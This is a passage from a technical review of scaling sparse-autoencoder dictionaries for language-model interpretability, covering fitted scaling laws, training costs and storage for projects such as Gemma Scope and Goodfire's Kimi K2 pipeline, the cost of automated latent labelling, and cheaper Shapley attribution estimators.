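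$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

With $k$ fixed, the first term is a power of the width. Doubling the width reduces it by 11% when $k = 32$ and by 18% when $k = 512$, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active. The second term is the floor, which is 0.20 at $k = 32$ and 0.16 at $k = 512$. Both values are well above the compute law's floor of 0.09. Because the two fits give different floors, I would not treat either fit's value as a measurement.

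Wider dictionaries also need more data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the error to level off grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so doubling the width takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and 3.1 times as much dictionary compute. For dictionaries eight times as wide, this exponent gives about 1.9 times the original relative compute, which falls between the half and four times in the two data columns of the previous section's last table. Gao and colleagues point out that the exponent can't stay below 1 forever, because the number of tokens that each latent learns from would shrink towards zero.

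With $k$ held at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 series needed more latents to reach the same error, and widening the dictionary reduced the error less for them. Keeping the width fixed as models grow therefore saves compute but makes the dictionary less accurate.

### Running GPT-4 on reconstructed activations

Reconstruction error gives equal weight to all variation in the activations, including variation that hardly affects the model's output. A more direct test replaces the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions and runs the rest of the model on them. With reconstructions from the 16-million-latent dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

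The same dictionary scores 98.2% on another common scale, where 0% is the loss when zeros replace the activations and 100% is the normal loss. But replacing a whole layer with zeros damages the model so badly that even a poor dictionary scores high. The 10% figure is a stricter measure, although it doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its ability, since loss changes slowly with compute. The team ran out of compute before this dictionary had converged, so longer training would probably have improved the result.

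Gao and colleagues tried three other measures, mostly on GPT-2 Small:

- For 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the label. Wider dictionaries generally contained better ones.
- Removing one latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the model's output scores, compared with about 60% for removing one coordinate of the activation.
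- Simple text patterns predicted the activity of latents better in wider and sparser dictionaries. Even so, most of what the dictionaries reconstructed remained unexplained by such patterns.

More active latents improved the first two measures but worsened the third, so no single $k$ was best on all three. On GPT-4, many latents still responded to a mixture of things when the team looked at random examples instead of those that activated the latents most strongly.

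### Separating new activations from repeated ones

A longer training run usually gives a dictionary both more optimization steps and a wider variety of activations, so Koriagin and colleagues varied the two separately. Their main experiment had 96 runs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, with four widths (16k to 128k latents), three totals of training activations counting repeats (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion) and eight quantities of unique activations. Training ranged from one pass over entirely unique activations to 128 passes over a small stored set. All the dictionaries used BatchTopK with an average L0 of 32.

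Variety probably matters because a dictionary can't learn a feature that is missing from its training activations, however many times they are repeated. If a feature appears in a share $p$ of activations, and the activations are independent, the chance that a set of $U$ activations misses it completely is $(1-p)^U$. For a feature that appears once in 100 million tokens, that chance is 82% with 20 million activations and 20% with 160 million. Real activations from the same document resemble one another, so the formula is only a rough guide.

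Explained variance rose quickly as the stored set grew, then levelled off. The table gives the results for 1.28 billion presentations. In it, "enough" means within 0.005 of the best explained variance at that width.

| Dictionary width | Best explained variance | Smallest tested set that was enough | Passes over the set | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 | 153 GiB |
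| 32k | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 | 305 GiB |
| 64k | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 | 610 GiB |
| 128k | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 | 1.19 TiB |

The 8- to 64-fold storage savings mentioned earlier come from this grid. Reusing activations can also save compute, because the model produces each one only once. In the previous section's break-even example, a set of 160 million activations would reduce the total from $2.9 \times 10^{19}$ to about $1.1 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The dictionary would then match sampled Shapley attribution in compute at about 160 inputs instead of 430. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times, so this saving is a calculation.

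To describe all 96 runs with one formula, they convert repeated data into an equivalent amount of fresh data. If each activation appears once and then $R$ more times, the effective count is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right].$$

The first few repeats count almost as much as new activations. Once $R$ is well above $R^*$, further repeats add almost nothing. The fitted $R^*$ falls from about 24 for 16k latents to about 8 for 128k, so wider dictionaries stop benefiting from repeats sooner. With 10 million unique activations and 1.28 billion presentations, the repeated data is equivalent to 249 million fresh activations for the narrowest dictionary and about 90 million for the widest.

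The full law for explained variance is

$$\mathrm{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,D^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}.$$

These constants fit the measurements with a typical error of 0.005 when $D$ is in thousands of latents and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is in millions of activations. For the widest dictionary on entirely fresh data, limited width lowers explained variance by 0.031 and limited data lowers it by 0.015. The remaining 0.24 shortfall from an explained variance of 1 comes from the ceiling of 0.760, which neither width nor data can raise.

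That ceiling seems to depend heavily on sparsity. A JumpReLU dictionary with 32k latents, about 100 active per token, reached 0.763, already slightly above the ceiling for 32 active latents. This dictionary also has a different design, but GPT-4's floor likewise fell as $k$ rose.

The law predicted data left out of the fit reasonably well. When fitted to the smallest and largest budgets, it predicted results at the middle one with a typical error of 0.003. When fitted to the three narrower widths, it predicted results for the 128k dictionary well at 1.28 billion presentations but less well at smaller budgets, where that dictionary was undertrained. Each configuration was run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

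### Extrapolating to 16 million latents

In the table, the required number of unique activations doubles each time the dictionary's width doubles. If this trend continued, a dictionary with 16 million latents would need about 20 billion unique activations, which would fill about 153 TiB at Llama's 8 KiB each. This is far outside the tested range, since such a dictionary would be 128 times as wide as the widest one tested.

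The uncertainty is large even if the relationship is a perfect power law. The tested sets differ in size by factors of two, so the true requirement could be between 10 and 20 million for 16k latents, and between 80 and 160 million for 128k. Extrapolating from those ranges gives a requirement of between about 2 billion and 100 billion for 16 million latents.

Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their dictionary of this size, about twice the central estimate, which would allow only two passes over a stored set. The two scaling patterns also can't both continue indefinitely, because a run can't contain more unique activations than the total it processes, counting repeats. A 128-fold increase in width multiplies the tokens needed for convergence by 23 under one pattern and the unique activations needed by 128 under the other.

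A plateau in explained variance is also weak evidence that the dictionary has found rare features. A feature that appears once in 100 million tokens contributes almost nothing to the total variance, so a dictionary could miss many such features and still come within 0.005 of the best score. Training a dictionary to capture rare features may take far more data than one would estimate from the table.

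Other measures gave mixed results as the stored set grew. Automated interpretation uses a language model to describe latents and test the descriptions. In the runs with 640 million presentations, its scores needed two to four times as many stored activations as explained variance did to come close to their best, though the differences were small. Results from linear probes on the latents hardly changed. Feature absorption, where a general latent stays inactive because a more specific one is active instead, did not improve steadily, and at 32k and 64k latents it got worse with more varied data.

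Koriagin and colleagues found the same levelling-off in three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. With 32k latents, explained variance fell from 0.796 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.743 on the 8-billion-parameter one, so the unexplained share grew by about a quarter. This agrees with the GPT-4 result that larger models need wider dictionaries, but the support is modest because explained variance also ranged from 0.681 to 0.713 between layers of the same Llama model.

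### Do wider dictionaries waste latents on curves?

The extra latents in a wider dictionary might only describe the same features in finer detail, whereas the case for wide dictionaries assumes that they find additional features. For example, if days of the week form a circle, a dictionary can approximate it with four latents, or more closely with 24 that each cover a short arc.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would become a serious problem. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface. They model training as allocating latents, with each new latent going wherever it reduces the expected loss most. A common feature manifold can therefore take up latents that would otherwise have gone to rare features.

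Suppose the $i$-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ with the number of latents $n$ allocated to it. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times more latents would find five times more features. In one simulation of this allocation, where only the most common feature was curved, 97 million of the 100 million latents were used to cover that feature, and only 3 million features were found.

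The strongest evidence that real dictionaries avoid this comes from small training experiments. When all the points lay on a sphere, dictionaries could keep using extra latents, in some cases more than 10,000. When the points' distance from the centre varied, extra latents stopped helping at about two per dimension. This distance represents a feature's strength, which varies in real features, so the second case is probably more realistic.

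Latents that share a curve should point in nearly the same direction, so Michaud and colleagues also looked for such latents in real dictionaries. They found few in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Some of these dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a very close neighbour, but in the one dictionary they examined closely, the neighbours were dead latents. Close pairs were more common in dictionaries for a vision model, but those could be duplicates.

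Nobody knows the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so it remains unclear whether larger dictionaries learn new features or cover old ones ever more finely. Reconstruction error follows a power law in both cases, so the smooth curves for GPT-4 don't show whether its larger dictionaries learned millions of new features.

### Cheaper ways to train

*Switch SAEs* reduce the compute needed for wide dictionaries by splitting them into smaller ones, called experts. A small routing network sends each activation to one expert, so a dictionary with eight experts computes only an eighth of its latents for each activation. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* that Switch SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small often reached the same error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the training compute.

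Switch SAEs save compute, but they reconstructed activations less well than TopK SAEs of the same width. One likely reason is that features don't divide neatly into groups, so several experts have to learn the same feature. Between 5% and 10% of Switch SAE latents had a near-duplicate, compared with none in the TopK dictionaries. The gap in reconstruction error narrowed as the dictionaries grew, which is encouraging for large runs, but duplicates also mean more latents to label.

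Results also depended on which activations the dictionary was trained on. With eight experts, explained variance on Gemma 2 2B fell only from 0.961 to 0.955 on the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. The drop was larger on the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks. Mudide and colleagues did not test whether duplicates interfere with steering or with tracing a model's computations.

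*DB-KSVD* returns to an older method of dictionary learning, which alternates between finding the best codes for the current latents and adjusting the latents to suit those codes. To find a code, it picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what is left. For activation B in the earlier two-dimensional example, the first step gives latent 1 a value of 2, and the second gives latent 2 a value of 1.5. The squared error is 0.75, compared with 1.75 for the SAE using the same two latents.

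The original algorithm, KSVD, was too slow for language models. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) reorganized it in *DB-KSVD* to process batches in parallel. Their version learned 4,096 latents from 2.6 million Gemma 2 2B activations in about 8 minutes, compared with an estimated 30 days or more for the standard version. On six tests from SAEBench, a benchmark for dictionaries, its results were broadly similar to those of SAEs, except that automated interpretation worked less well.

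Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods may score alike because both are close to the best possible performance. If so, the simple encoder in SAEs is not a serious handicap. But the tests may also be too coarse to separate the methods. The comparison was also limited to dictionaries with at most 16,384 latents. The algorithm stores the overlap between every pair of latents, which is manageable at that width, but at 16 million latents the table would have $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries and take up more than a petabyte.

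The paper also draws on a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions about the activations, the number of samples needed to identify a dictionary grows at least as fast as the square of its width. Starting from 160 million activations for 128k latents, squared growth would require 2.6 trillion activations for 16 million latents, compared with 20 billion under linear growth. The theory concerns recovering the correct directions, while the experiments measured reconstruction. A dictionary can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions, so the plateau may not mean that there is enough data to find the correct ones.

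### Models trained with concepts built in

The experiments on GPT-4 and Qwen3 suggest that larger models are harder to cover with a dictionary of fixed width. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, trains language models with a *concept module* just before the output. The module represents each activation as the sum of three parts: known concepts from a library of more than 33,000 with human labels, further concepts the model learns by itself, and a remainder.

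In *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), Guide Labs trained models across three orders of magnitude of compute and tracked four properties: how accurately the module detects labelled concepts, how little the known and discovered parts overlap, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how well the words each concept promotes match its label. All four improved with compute. Model size mattered most for detection and overlap, while the amount of training text mattered most for the match with human labels. The paper suggests that a larger activation has more room to keep concepts apart.

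The forecasts for the company's 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, were good for three of the properties, but the result for overlap is less clear. The model's overlap score was 1.55, where lower is better. A fit based on total compute had predicted a worse score, 2.16. A fit that treated parameters and training text separately matched the small models more closely, but it had predicted a much better score, 0.62. Overlap also rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, which Madsen and colleagues attribute partly to the training schedule.

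None of this shows that ordinary dictionaries work better on larger models. Guide Labs' training directly rewards detecting the labelled concepts and keeping the two parts separate, so a larger model may improve on those measures just as it would on any other training objective. An ordinary dictionary is trained afterwards on fixed activations, and ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping its features easy to separate.

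The concept library also stays the same size as the model grows, so larger models have more dimensions for the same concepts and crowding should ease. If an ordinary model represents more features as it gets larger, those features may fill the extra dimensions, and a dictionary would have to find those features without labels.

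## What it took to train dictionaries on the largest models

Fitted scaling laws don't account for failed runs, disk speeds or the work of reading millions of latents. Groups that trained dictionaries on very large models have reported some of these details, but most disclose only part of the resources they used.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer model in 2023, but it remained unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents and used the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty. All three decomposed the residual stream at the middle layer, where the team expected to find abstract features. On average, fewer than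 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

Anthropic did not disclose the model's size or the number of training tokens, so outsiders can't work out what the runs cost. Templeton and colleagues planned them by using smaller runs to find the best way to divide a compute budget between dictionary width and training steps. As the budget grew, the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They judged these smaller runs by training loss, which they called only a proxy for interpretability.

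Dead latents were a serious problem. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary never became active, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents, roughly 12 million. Some of the dead latents may have been active too rarely to show up in the sample. Still, the GPT-4 dictionary described earlier had only 7% dead latents by the same test, so the training method, rather than the model's size, probably caused the waste.

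The live latents included one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for errors in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images even though the training data was all text. One latent was active on functions that add numbers. When the team set it to five times its maximum and asked about a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and described the function as returning a sum.

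Because those examples were hand-picked, the team also compared 100 random latents from the smallest dictionary with 100 random neurons, and found the latents easier to interpret on average. The latents were also not just copies of neurons, since for 82% of those sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

Wider dictionaries split old concepts into more latents and added new concepts. The smallest dictionary had one San Francisco latent, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The two wider dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest.

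Templeton and colleagues argued that training a dictionary is worth the large initial effort because finding a relevant latent afterwards takes only a prompt or two, while a linear probe needs its own labelled examples for each concept. In a few case studies, they built probes from the same handful of examples they had used to find the latents. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as intended. This is a weak test of probes because they are normally trained on many more examples.

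### How rare a concept can a dictionary find?

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To see why some concepts were missing, they took 100 to 200 one-word names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text like the training data.

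The dictionaries usually had latents for common concepts but not for rare ones. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is about one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens takes about a billion live latents.

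Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern comes from Zipf's law, which says that the frequency of the $n$-th most common item is roughly proportional to $1/n$. If a dictionary learns the most common concepts first, then one with ten times as many latents should learn concepts that are ten times rarer.

The rule has two caveats. A concept without its own latent may still be present as a combination of latents. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. The dictionaries' training data also closely resembled the model's own, so it is unclear whether rare concepts were hard for the dictionary to learn or hard for the model to represent.

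If training each latent takes a fixed number of examples of its concept, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents, $n$. Koriagin and colleagues later found the same linear growth for unique activations. For GPT-4, the data requirement grew more slowly, as $n^{0.65}$.

The team thought it was probably orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features, and that finding them all, in every layer, would take "much more compute" than training the model itself. In the earlier calculation, dictionaries at 100 sites of an 8-billion-parameter model added only 0.1% to its training compute because they were much narrower, with 131,072 latents each. If data grows in proportion to width, compute grows with the square of the width. The 100 dictionaries would then match the model's training compute at about 4 million latents each, and would take more than 60,000 times as much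 at a billion latents each.

So the statement is plausible if a layer has many millions of features worth finding, but Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of that number.

### Gemma Scope and the cost of covering every layer

Google DeepMind instead covered smaller models thoroughly. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 JumpReLU dictionaries for the open Gemma 2 models, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. The dictionaries cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models. The 27-billion-parameter model has dictionaries at only three layers. Widths range from 16,000 to about a million latents, and each dictionary was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

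The project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, close to what the earlier estimate of $12dD$ operations per token predicts. Applied to every dictionary in the release, at five sparsity levels each, that estimate gives about $5.9 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or 19% of GPT-3's roughly $3.1 \times 10^{23}$. Training each dictionary at a single sparsity level would have taken only about a fifth of the compute.

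Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 PiB of activations. At 32-bit precision, 8 billion activations from one site of the 9-billion-parameter model fill about 100 TiB. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Storage was worthwhile because they wanted to retrain dictionaries with new settings. If they had known the right settings in advance, they would have favoured generating activations during training. Given the later results on reusing activations, they might also have needed less storage.

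Reading the stored activations fast enough was harder than finding space to store them. An SAE has few layers, so it processes each batch quickly. With 131,000 latents, a batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, or about a day for 8 billion tokens. Training one such dictionary required reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk, and the team was training many at once. It set up shared servers that read each activation from disk and passed it to several training jobs. A job that fell behind could fetch the batches it had missed.

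### Gemma Scope 2 and tools that span several layers

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) extended coverage to every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each of the three sites per layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents. At four selected depths, the residual stream also has dictionaries with up to a million latents. In its December 2025 announcement, *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind reported about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as for the first project, and over 1 trillion trained parameters in total.

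For the chat versions of the models, the team took the dictionaries from the base models and trained them further on conversations made up of real users' prompts and Gemma's responses.

The release also includes *transcoders* for every layer of all five models. An SAE reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its latents describe a step of the computation. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which makes it easier to follow a computation through the model. In an example from the 1-billion-parameter model, a cross-layer transcoder needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on a prediction.

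McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only on the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models because the number of transcoder parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. If each layer keeps the same number of latents, doubling the layers doubles both the total number of latents and the number of layers each latent writes to. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has 26 layers, which gives 351 combinations of a reading layer and a writing layer. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers, which gives 1,953 combinations, and it also has longer activation vectors. In the earlier crosscoder example, the number of parameters grew only linearly with the number of layers because the total number of latents was fixed.

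Code that skips inactive latents makes computation grow roughly linearly again, but all the weights still have to fit in memory, so the team split them across many devices. It also initialized the weights from trained single-layer SAEs, leaving out latents in later layers that duplicated earlier ones. The latents' directions stayed fairly close to their starting points during training, which suggests that the single-layer SAEs, which take less compute to train, had already learned much of what the multi-layer dictionaries needed.

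All five models have crosscoders that cover four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Researchers can also use single-layer transcoders to trace a computation through every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model, although they may have to follow more latents than they would with a cross-layer transcoder.

### From DeepSeek R1 to a trillion parameters

The largest models with known dictionaries have had much thinner coverage. In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire released two dictionaries for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Both cover layer 37, with one trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. The mathematics dictionary expands 7,168-dimensional activations by a factor of four, to 28,672 latents, according to the configuration file in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet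 has more than a thousand times as many latents.

The dictionaries still contained latents for reasoning behaviour such as backtracking. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* also reports two odd findings about steering, which it describes as preliminary. Steering failed at the very start of R1's reasoning and worked only after a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". When the researchers steered some latents too strongly, the model returned to its normal behaviour before it became incoherent.

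A dictionary this narrow has about 400 million parameters, so the difficult part is running the model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, to collect activations for 3 billion tokens. This would take almost a year at 100 tokens per second, so Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for serving large models quickly to many users.

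Such programs get their speed by joining tokens from unrelated texts into one batch, cutting long texts into chunks and splitting the model across several GPUs. All of this makes it harder to collect complete activations and keep track of the token each one belongs to. Goodfire's pipeline has five steps:

1. The company prepares complete texts, including any responses from the model, before collecting activations. The model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel, which is called *prefill*. Producing new text one token at a time is much slower, and the pipeline skips it.
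2. Eight GPUs each compute part of a layer and then combine their results. The pipeline captures the residual stream just after this synchronisation point, when the activation is complete, so it doesn't have to assemble the parts itself.
3. The GPU copies the activation to a reserved area of its own memory. This is fast, and the model continues with its next computation.
4. A small record of the copy's location and the token's source goes into a queue. A separate process waits for the copy to finish and then moves it to the computer's main memory.
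5. Another process separates the mixed batches into individual texts, works out each token's original position, compresses the activations and writes them to disk.

The last three steps are asynchronous, so the model doesn't wait for them. A node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second while saving activations. Ten nodes collected activations for all 3 billion tokens in about six hours, or 480 GPU-hours, and the compressed files took up about 33 TB. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would have taken closer to a week on the same hardware.

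Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 32 billion of them on any one token. Running it on 3 billion tokens therefore takes about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations, roughly ten times as many as generating the activations in the earlier example with an 8-billion-parameter model. Each GPU averaged about $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, a little over a quarter of the speed assumed in that example.

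All of this was for one layer. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, and saving them all at the same compression would take about 2 PB. The model would not need to run again, but each node would have to write more than 9 GB per second instead of about 150 MB, so the disks might well become the bottleneck.

Goodfire trained a dictionary on the activations and used it to steer the model's reasoning during generation. The post is good evidence that collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model is practical. But it gives no dictionary width, explained variance or other benchmark of quality, so it provides very little evidence about how well the dictionary describes the model.

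### Dictionaries released in 2026

The 2026 releases have mostly added layers and model families rather than larger models. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team released 544 dictionaries, two for the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The largest models are a standard model with 27 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion. Each dictionary has between 32,000 and 128,000 latents. Almost all have a negligible number of dead latents because the team used the same extra loss term that Gao and colleagues used on GPT-4. In describing the training, the team doesn't give the number of tokens, the compute or the storage.

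Smaller groups can now also train dictionaries for every layer of a fairly large model. An independent release, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, has a dictionary with 40,960 latents for each of the model's 64 layers. Each dictionary was trained on only 110 million tokens of code. If all 64 were trained from one set of model runs, the whole project took about $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or about 16 hours on the single chip assumed in the break-even example. Gemma Scope took well over 2,000 times as many operations.

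Training on so little data probably makes the dictionary less accurate. Under the law that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1 8B, explained variance is about 0.05 lower with 110 million tokens than with unlimited data, and 0.015 lower with 1.28 billion. Because code is narrower than general text, the drop may be smaller on code and larger on everything else.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and still described training as expensive and open dictionaries as scarce. Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse latents, lists dictionaries for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, as well as a January 2025 dictionary from Goodfire for one layer of Llama 3.3 70B.

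Models have kept growing. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The largest open-weight model with a publicly reported dictionary appears to be Kimi K2 Thinking, which is just over a third of that size.

The table gives the figures for the main projects. Dashes mark figures missing from the papers and posts discussed above.

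| Model | Sites covered | Latents per dictionary | Tokens per dictionary | Compute | Activations stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (size undisclosed) | Middle layer | 1 million, 4 million, 34 million | — | — | — |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Three sites at every layer | 16,000 to 1 million | 4–16 billion | Over 20% of GPT-3's, including 27B | About 20 PiB, including 27B |
| Gemma 2 27B | Three layers | 131,000 | 8 billion | Included above | Included above |
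| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Three sites at every layer | 16,000 to 1 million | — | — | About 110 PB |
| DeepSeek R1, 671B | One layer | 28,672 (mathematics) | — | — | — |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | One layer | — | 3 billion collected | 480 GPU-hours for collection only | 33 TB |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, up to 35B | Residual stream at every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 | — | — | — |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Every layer | 40,960 | 110 million | — | — |

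Full coverage of the layers currently stops at around 30 billion parameters. For the larger models, the public evidence comes from single layers.

### What it costs to label the latents

Nobody can label millions of latents by hand, so most of the cost of labeling comes from automated interpretation. A language model writes a description from passages where the latent is active, and a second step scores the description on other passages.

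Scoring used to take the most compute. In the older method, called simulation, a language model estimates the latent's activity at every token. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI tested two methods that take less compute. In *detection*, the model picks out the passages in which the latent is active. In *fuzzing*, it gets passages with some words highlighted and predicts whether those words activated the latent. A test on five passages takes about 790 tokens with these methods, compared with nearly 26,000 for simulation.

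For 1.5 million latents from GPT-2, EleutherAI estimated a total of $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. The group also gave prices per million latents, as of July 2024:

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a description | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing, five passages | $125 | $2,540 |
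| Simulation, five passages | $4,700 | $96,000 |

At these prices, describing the 12 million live latents of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary and testing each description once would cost about $3,400 with the cheaper model and $71,000 with the other. But each test uses only five passages. EleutherAI used 70 passages per latent in its own experiments, which takes 14 tests and would raise the totals to about $23,000 and $470,000.

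Prices have fallen since then. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models, generated the label "people's names" that Neuronpedia shows for a latent in the Llama 3.3 70B dictionary. At its launch prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, describing a million latents and running one short test on each would cost about $190. A billion latents would cost about $190,000, far less than training a dictionary of that width.

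Cheap labels can still be poor, which is a separate problem from whether the scores measure the right thing. Descriptions based only on the examples that activated a latent most strongly were too narrow to predict weaker activity, so EleutherAI got better results by sampling from the whole range of activation strengths. Some latents have no visible pattern in the text that activates them. One latent in a small model called Pythia was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, and the labelling model could not identify what they had in common. It produced the right description only after it was given the output words the latent promoted, which were "her", "she" and "herself".

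## Experiments on making Shapley attribution cheaper

Exact Shapley values take too much compute to calculate for long inputs, so other methods approximate them. Some sample subsets of the input parts, some train a second network to predict the values, and others assume that the model's output has a simple structure.

### Sampling orders of arrival

*Permutation sampling* draws random orders of arrival, like the rows of the earlier table for "not very good", and averages each part's contribution over them. Each order takes about one masked pass per part, so the 16,384 passes in the break-even example are enough for 64 orders of a 256-token input.

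The estimates always add up to the right total because the contributions within each order do, but individual estimates can be far from the true values. "Not" contributes −1 in half of the six orders and −11 in the other half, so its true value is −6 and an estimate from a single order is always off by 5. With 64 random orders, the typical error for a part that varies this much is about 0.6.

Pairing each order with its reverse can remove much of this error. In the order "not, very, good", "not" contributes −1, and in the reverse order it contributes −11. The average is −6, which is its exact Shapley value. Every pair of orders gives the exact value for every word in this example, because an interaction between two words is credited to whichever is added later, so averaging an order with its reverse splits the credit equally. Interactions among three or more words aren't split equally this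 way, so some error can remain.

### KernelSHAP and its regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, finds the same values by regression. It looks for one number per input part such that adding up the numbers for the parts present predicts the model's masked outputs as well as possible:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<n}\pi(S)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

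The numbers must also add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. With the weights $\pi(S)$, solving the regression over all subsets gives exactly the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP samples subsets according to these weights and solves the regression on the sample. The weights are largest for very small and very large subsets, where the effect of a single part is easiest to see.

For three words, all six weights are equal, and the solution is −6, +1 and +2, as before. The best fit can still be poor. This one predicts an output of 2 for "good" alone, but the model gives 6.

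Several newer estimators have guarantees on their error. *RelShap* (2026) describes Leverage SHAP, which keeps KernelSHAP's regression but chooses subsets by their leverage, a measure of how strongly one data point can influence a fitted regression. A subset's leverage depends only on its size, so the method divides its budget among sizes and samples evenly within each.

The guarantees are loose. *Adalina* (2026) gives upper limits on the number of passes an unbiased version of KernelSHAP needs, with and without leverage sampling. Both limits grow as $n\log n/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error over all the values together (the root of the summed squares). For 256 parts and outputs between −1 and 1, 16,384 passes guarantee an error of no more than about 2 with 95% confidence, but the values themselves add up to at most 2. Real errors are probably much smaller than the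 guaranteed limit.

Another approach fits a simpler model, or *proxy*, to the original model's outputs on masked inputs. Exact Shapley values are easy to compute for some proxies, such as sums of decision trees. Sampling is then needed only to estimate the Shapley values of the difference between the model and the proxy. Because Shapley values are linear, adding these estimates to the proxy's exact values gives estimates for the original model.

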